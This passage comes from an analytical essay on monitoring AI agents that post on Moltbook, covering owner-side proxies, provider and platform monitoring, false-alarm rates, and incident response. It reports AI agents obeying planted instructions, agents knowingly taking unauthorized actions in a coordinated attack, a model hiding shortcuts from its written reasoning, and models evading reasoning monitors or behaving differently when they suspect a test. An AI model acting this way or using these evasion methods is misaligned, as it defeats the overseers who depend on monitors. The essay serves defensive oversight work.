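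A second device avoids both problems. Suppose an owner sets up the kind of proxy that IMDA recommends and gives the Moltbook account key to the proxy but not to the agent. The agent sends each draft to the proxy, which checks it against a few fixed rules, such as no more than six posts an hour and nothing that looks like a password. These rules would still apply if the agent forgot its instructions or took new ones from a stranger. A language model then reads the draft and holds back anything suspicious until the owner responds. The proxy keeps a copy of every draft on its own disk, where the agent cannot edit it. The proxy would also have to block direct connections to Moltbook, or the agent could register a second account and post from that.

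The monitor's reading would cost the owner at most about 24 cents a day, assuming a price of one dollar per million tokens. A heartbeat in a fresh session uses at most about 5,000 tokens, so 48 heartbeats a day use at most about 240,000.

The owner's attention is the scarcer resource. If an agent writes 144 comments a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the owner gets about ten false alarms a week. If one comment in 1,000 is harmful, the owner also gets roughly one real alarm a week. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore flags that are too frequent or too complicated.

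The best evidence that such a monitor can help is Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which an automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than human testers did. Those were programming commands, however, and an unfair remark about a stranger may be harder to detect. Few agents have such a monitor. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often build agents without runtime monitoring or a systematic way to recover from failures.

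Owners have little reason to install a monitor that protects strangers, so more of them would probably have one if OpenClaw included it and turned it on by default.

### At the model provider

A provider can compare what its customers' agents read. If 300 agents read the same planted instruction in one night, the provider has 300 copies of it. The provider can also refuse further calls from an account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring after launch and action against accounts among the safeguards for its newest large model.

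A model provider can easily lose track of an agent. Wang and colleagues describe a layer in OpenClaw that lets an agent switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others according to price, performance or availability. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun switched it between providers, so none of them had the whole record. Each call to a model can include the agent's recent history, so a provider may still see some of what the agent did with a rival's model.

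Providers also have mixed incentives. A provider that blocks a customer loses revenue, and the customer can connect a different model within minutes. Close monitoring would also require reading a lot of private material, because heartbeats include the owner's conversations by default. Monitoring can be incomplete even in a company's own offices, where it controls every machine. Outside testers found gaps in a leading laboratory's internal monitoring of its agents.

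### On the platform

Moltbook can read what agents post on it without anyone's permission. Agents published nearly 43,000 posts on January 31, the peak of the site's first week, according to Li. If each post were 100 words long, reading them all would take about 5.7 million tokens and cost less than six dollars a day at the same assumed price. The site also had 3.86 million comments in two weeks, or about 276,000 a day. Reading those too would add perhaps $40 a day, which Meta can afford.

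Knowing what to look for is hard. *When Agents Talk* identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook, and no single rule would catch them all.

Mass posting should be the easiest to stop. In Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all in one day. The busiest posted 46,074, or about one every two seconds if it kept going all day. A limit of one comment every 20 seconds would have held it to 4,320 a day. The platform could enforce such a limit without using a language model or deciding whether a person or an agent is behind the account.

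Li reports that the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%, and in the abstract attributes the drop to "platform intervention." This is the best-known result of platform action on Moltbook, but the evidence that Moltbook caused the drop is weak. Li does not say what Moltbook did, and the flood lasted essentially one day, which may be all its operator had planned.

Li also changed the data collection method at about the same time. Until February 5, Li collected every comment, but afterward collected them mainly from posts that already had at least 20 comments. The four accounts had targeted posts with few upvotes, usually within minutes of publication, so a smaller flood could have continued on posts that Li no longer sampled.

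Other accounts partly took over. One wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours, and another wrote 6,705 about three seconds apart. Li concludes that platforms should look for unusual patterns in general, because operators change their timing once a platform can detect it.

Moltbook does not seem to have consistently enforced even its simplest limit, since Exame found three accounts that posted about ten times as often as the rules allow. Those accounts may have had permission, but Moltbook could detect accounts that exceed the limit with a single database query.

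Moltbook could also rely on its users to report or downvote bad posts, as many forums do. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site's moderation tools had little effect in its first weeks. Downvotes largely did not work, and an account's karma, its reputation score, barely reflected the quality of its posts.

A suspension also covers only one site, so an agent suspended from Moltbook can carry on elsewhere. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists other social networks for agents, including MoltX and Clawk, which resemble X, and Moltline, a messaging service.

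### Agents that warn each other

Agents might do some of this work themselves by warning each other. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from the site's early days. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any term from a list that included "run," "use," "should" and "how to." By this test, 7,173 posts (18.4%) could prompt other agents to act. They then searched the comments for phrases such as "unsafe," "risky" and "don't do this."

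A larger share of comments were warnings on action-inducing posts than on other posts. Manik and Wang take this as early evidence that agents regulate each other. But most comments were neutral, and overall, more comments endorsed a post than warned against it.

The word list is a crude measure of risk, since it counts "You should read this poem" as action-inducing but may miss a dangerous link with a friendly description. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent followed an instruction, or whether a warning stopped one from doing so.

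Most posts in their data had no warning because they had no comments. The data contains 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of posts received none. Some comments may be missing because the archive they used consists of periodic snapshots, but other studies also find that agents on Moltbook post much more than they converse.

A warning also comes too late for any agent that reads the post before the warning appears. The warning itself comes from a stranger, who could be an attacker warning agents against a genuine security update. An attacker could also have a dozen accounts praise a malicious update. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. During the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent that had stopped on its own continued after another agent posted "GO."

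Peer correction is therefore too unreliable to protect anyone by itself, but the warnings could help a platform decide which posts to check first. A post that several long-established accounts call unsafe deserves a closer look, especially if those accounts have different owners.

### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time it raises a flag, because harmful posts are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If *b* is the share of posts that are bad, the share of its flags that are right is:

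0.95*b* ÷ (0.95*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 43,000 posts a day. The first row uses the share of early content in which the Simula researchers found prompt injection, and the second uses the 10a Labs figure for plainly malicious posts. The third row uses an invented figure for a rarer kind of harm, such as a damaging lie about a named person.

| Share of posts that are bad | Bad posts | Bad posts caught | Good posts flagged | Flags that are right |
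|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 1,118 | 1,062 | 419 | 72% |
| 1.48% | 636 | 605 | 424 | 59% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 41 | 430 | 9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly all posts are good in every row, but the number of correct flags falls from over a thousand to 41. For nine in ten flags to be correct in the last row, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 good posts.

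The practical effect depends on what happens after a flag. One moderator spending a minute on each flag could review the last row's roughly 470 a day in eight hours. Comments would add about 3,000 flags a day, enough work for another six or seven moderators. Meta could afford to hire them.

When the monitor is wrong, automatically suspending an account does far more damage than holding a post back for a few minutes. A harmless agent that posts 48 times a day, the most Moltbook's rule allows, has a 38% chance of at least one false flag each day if the errors are independent. A platform that suspended accounts after a single flag would soon suspend most of its busiest members.

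A second monitor can help. If it rechecks only the flagged posts, with the same accuracy and errors unrelated to the first monitor's, the last row would have 39 correct flags and four false ones, so 90% would be right. But two similar models may make the same mistakes. The second check would be more independent if it used a different kind of evidence, such as the timing of the account's posts or the transcript on the owner's machine.

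Attackers also reword malicious posts to get them past the monitor. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The platform can respond by counting flags per account, because a legitimate account is rarely flagged 19 times in a row.

### Whether agents' reasoning will stay readable

Besides posts, a monitor at the provider, and sometimes one on the owner's machine, can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts (often called its chain of thought). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning offers a useful but fragile opportunity to catch models that intend to misbehave. The July attack showed how useful it can be, because many of the agents openly described what they were doing as unauthorized.

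It may already be getting less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated."

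Training can cause this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In effect, the penalty had partly taught the model not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

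Models can also hide their reasoning when they have a motive to. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that in Google's tests, the finished model's reasoning was readable by default. The model could often defeat a monitor that read its reasoning, but doing so made it worse at hard tasks. This is reassuring about long cyberattacks, which require a lot of planning, but less so about Moltbook, because a capable model needs hardly any reasoning to write a nasty comment.

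Inc. Russia reports that, in an OpenAI study of the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, newer models also needed less written reasoning for hard tasks. According to the study, a model's ability to control its reasoning does not prove that it will deceive anyone, and in some tests models with more of this control were no better at evading monitors. An earlier OpenAI study found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to check but uses more computing power, so companies have a financial reason to prefer the larger one.

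Readable reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have given the monitor plausible excuses for the violations, but OpenAI does not explain the result or say how many records the test covered. In other tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

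The two models also came from the same company, and UK AISI warns that related models may share blind spots. The institute says its evaluations were less effective because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. An owner would do better to choose a monitor from a different company than the agent's model.

A monitor's test score may also not carry over to ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will make its ordinary behavior look safer than it is. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Exame reports that six OpenAI models voiced such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of examined episodes of real use of OpenAI's programming agent.

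If agents' reasoning became unreadable, it would matter less for a forum than inside an AI company. Moltbook never receives the reasoning, so its monitor would work as before. Someone also has to understand a post for it to do harm, so a lie about a dentist, for example, would not hurt the dentist's reputation if it were written in a code that readers couldn't understand.

Reid and colleagues warn that when only other agents need to understand a message, agents may drift toward compressed formats that people cannot read, and that no one on an open network is responsible for preventing this. They suggest requiring a readable explanation alongside each such message, but note that the explanation may not match what the agents are really doing.

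### Links between the monitors

Each of these monitors lacks something another has. Moltbook can detect that an agent has posted a malicious link, but not whether the cause was its owner, a stranger's planted text or the agent's own reasoning. The owner's transcript might show the cause, but nobody has built a way to combine it with Moltbook's data.

Shared incident reports would be the simplest measure. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) compares them to flight recorders, with a common format that would record the sequence of an agent's decisions without revealing how a company's product works. Investigators could then find attacks that don't show up in any single agent's record. The reports need not contain anything private. If Moltbook finds a planted instruction, for example, it can send the text to other platforms and model providers, which can search their own records for it.

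An agreed way to suspend agents would be harder to set up. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels," which are separate website entrances for agents. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, the site could close that entrance and leave the one for people open. Moltbook already works like this, because agents post through its programming interface and people only watch. The shutdown after the database leak simultaneously stopped every agent from posting.

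Moltbook also has a less drastic tool, the checklist that its agents fetch from the company every 30 minutes. If the company added a line telling agents to ignore a certain thread, it could reach most active agents within half an hour. But an attacker who gained control of the checklist could reach them just as quickly, so agents would need a way to verify that it came from the company.

No mechanism halts agents across multiple sites the way circuit breakers halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. According to Reid and colleagues, even withdrawing an agent's credentials is difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check them. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

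Their report also assumes that an organization governs at least one of the agents in any interaction. It leaves interactions between personal agents, which make up most of Moltbook, to future work.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level AI might first appear as a group of specialized agents, none of which has such general abilities alone. Safety tests of single agents could miss it, so the researchers propose building safeguards into the places where agents interact. In these "sandbox economies," agents would deal with each other under market rules, with audits, reputation scores and human oversight.

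*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that such a sandbox can be more or less permeable. Agents for high-risk work might first have to prove themselves in a sealed one. Moltbook is about as permeable as a sandbox can be, since its agents take what they read back to their owners' computers. Sealing it would make it safer, but would also stop agents from bringing useful ideas back to owners who want them.

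One part of the proposal would work on Moltbook without changes to the platform. As Reid and colleagues describe it, Tomašev and colleagues would map which agents influence which others and look for unusual concentrations of influence. In the July attack, such a map might have revealed the coordinating agent without anyone having to read the transcripts. Meta has the posts and private messages it would need to draw one for Moltbook.

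It is less clear who would pay for any of this. Chan and colleagues expect companies to build oversight layers because these layers make agents more usable, but doubt that the market will provide enough of them. They give the example of social media companies, which have not offered users much control over sensational content. Such control would make their sites more pleasant but could reduce advertising revenue. Companies have even less reason to build links with competitors, since each would pay for reports that mostly protect other companies' users.

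### One harmful post, step by step

Suppose an agent posts a repair for OpenClaw's heartbeat on Moltbook, and the repair is a command that sends the saved passwords on the reader's computer to a stranger. Another 10,000 agents visit Moltbook every half hour, at evenly spread times, and each reads the 25 newest posts.

At 43,000 posts a day, a post stays among the 25 newest for about 50 seconds. In that time, about 280 of the 10,000 agents will fetch it. A monitor that takes a minute to react will be too late for all of them, though it could still protect agents that come across the post later, for example because it has attracted upvotes.

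The check therefore has to happen before publication. Moltbook already holds each post until the agent has solved the garbled math puzzle. It could run a monitor during that pause and hold back suspicious posts for a moderator. This would delay about 430 good posts a day, which matters little on a forum where few authors are waiting for an answer.

If the post gets through anyway, the response has eight steps.

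| Step | Who would take it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag the post | Platform | The technology does; early studies found little working moderation on Moltbook |
| 2. Confirm the flag and hide the post | Platform | Yes, where a moderator is available |
| 3. Suspend the account | Platform | Yes, on that site only |
| 4. List the agents that fetched the post | Platform | Possible if it keeps request logs; no known practice |
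| 5. Notify the owners | Platform | Contact details exist for verified owners; no known routine |
| 6. Stop the agent and find out why it posted | Owner | Yes, by hand |
| 7. Refuse to serve the agent | Model provider | Yes, for its own customers; a platform has no agreed way to ask |
| 8. Warn other platforms | Platform | No shared system |

The owners of the 280 agents that fetched the post need a notice even more urgently than the owner of the agent that wrote it. If an agent ran the command, its owner has to replace every saved password and remove the planted text from the agent's memory, even if Moltbook hides the post.

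Moltbook would be unable to reach many of these owners. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link between an agent and a human as optional. If the 280 agents had verified owners at the same rate as all registered agents, 7.3%, Moltbook could notify about 20 people.

A notice can also fail to reach an owner who has an address on file. Many people give their agents access to their email, so a compromised agent may read the warning first and could archive or delete it. A text message to the owner's phone would be safer if the agent cannot read those too. Attackers would soon send false notices telling owners to install a fake repair, so a real notice should contain no link or command and should ask the owner to log in to Moltbook in the usual way.

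The owner then has to act on the problem, which does not always happen. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, knew about the angry reaction and did not shut the agent down. Moltbook could keep the account suspended until its owner logs in, reads the post and confirms that they have dealt with the cause. That would give an owner who wants the agent back on the forum a reason to look at what it did. If the owner has lost interest and does not respond, the account would stay suspended.
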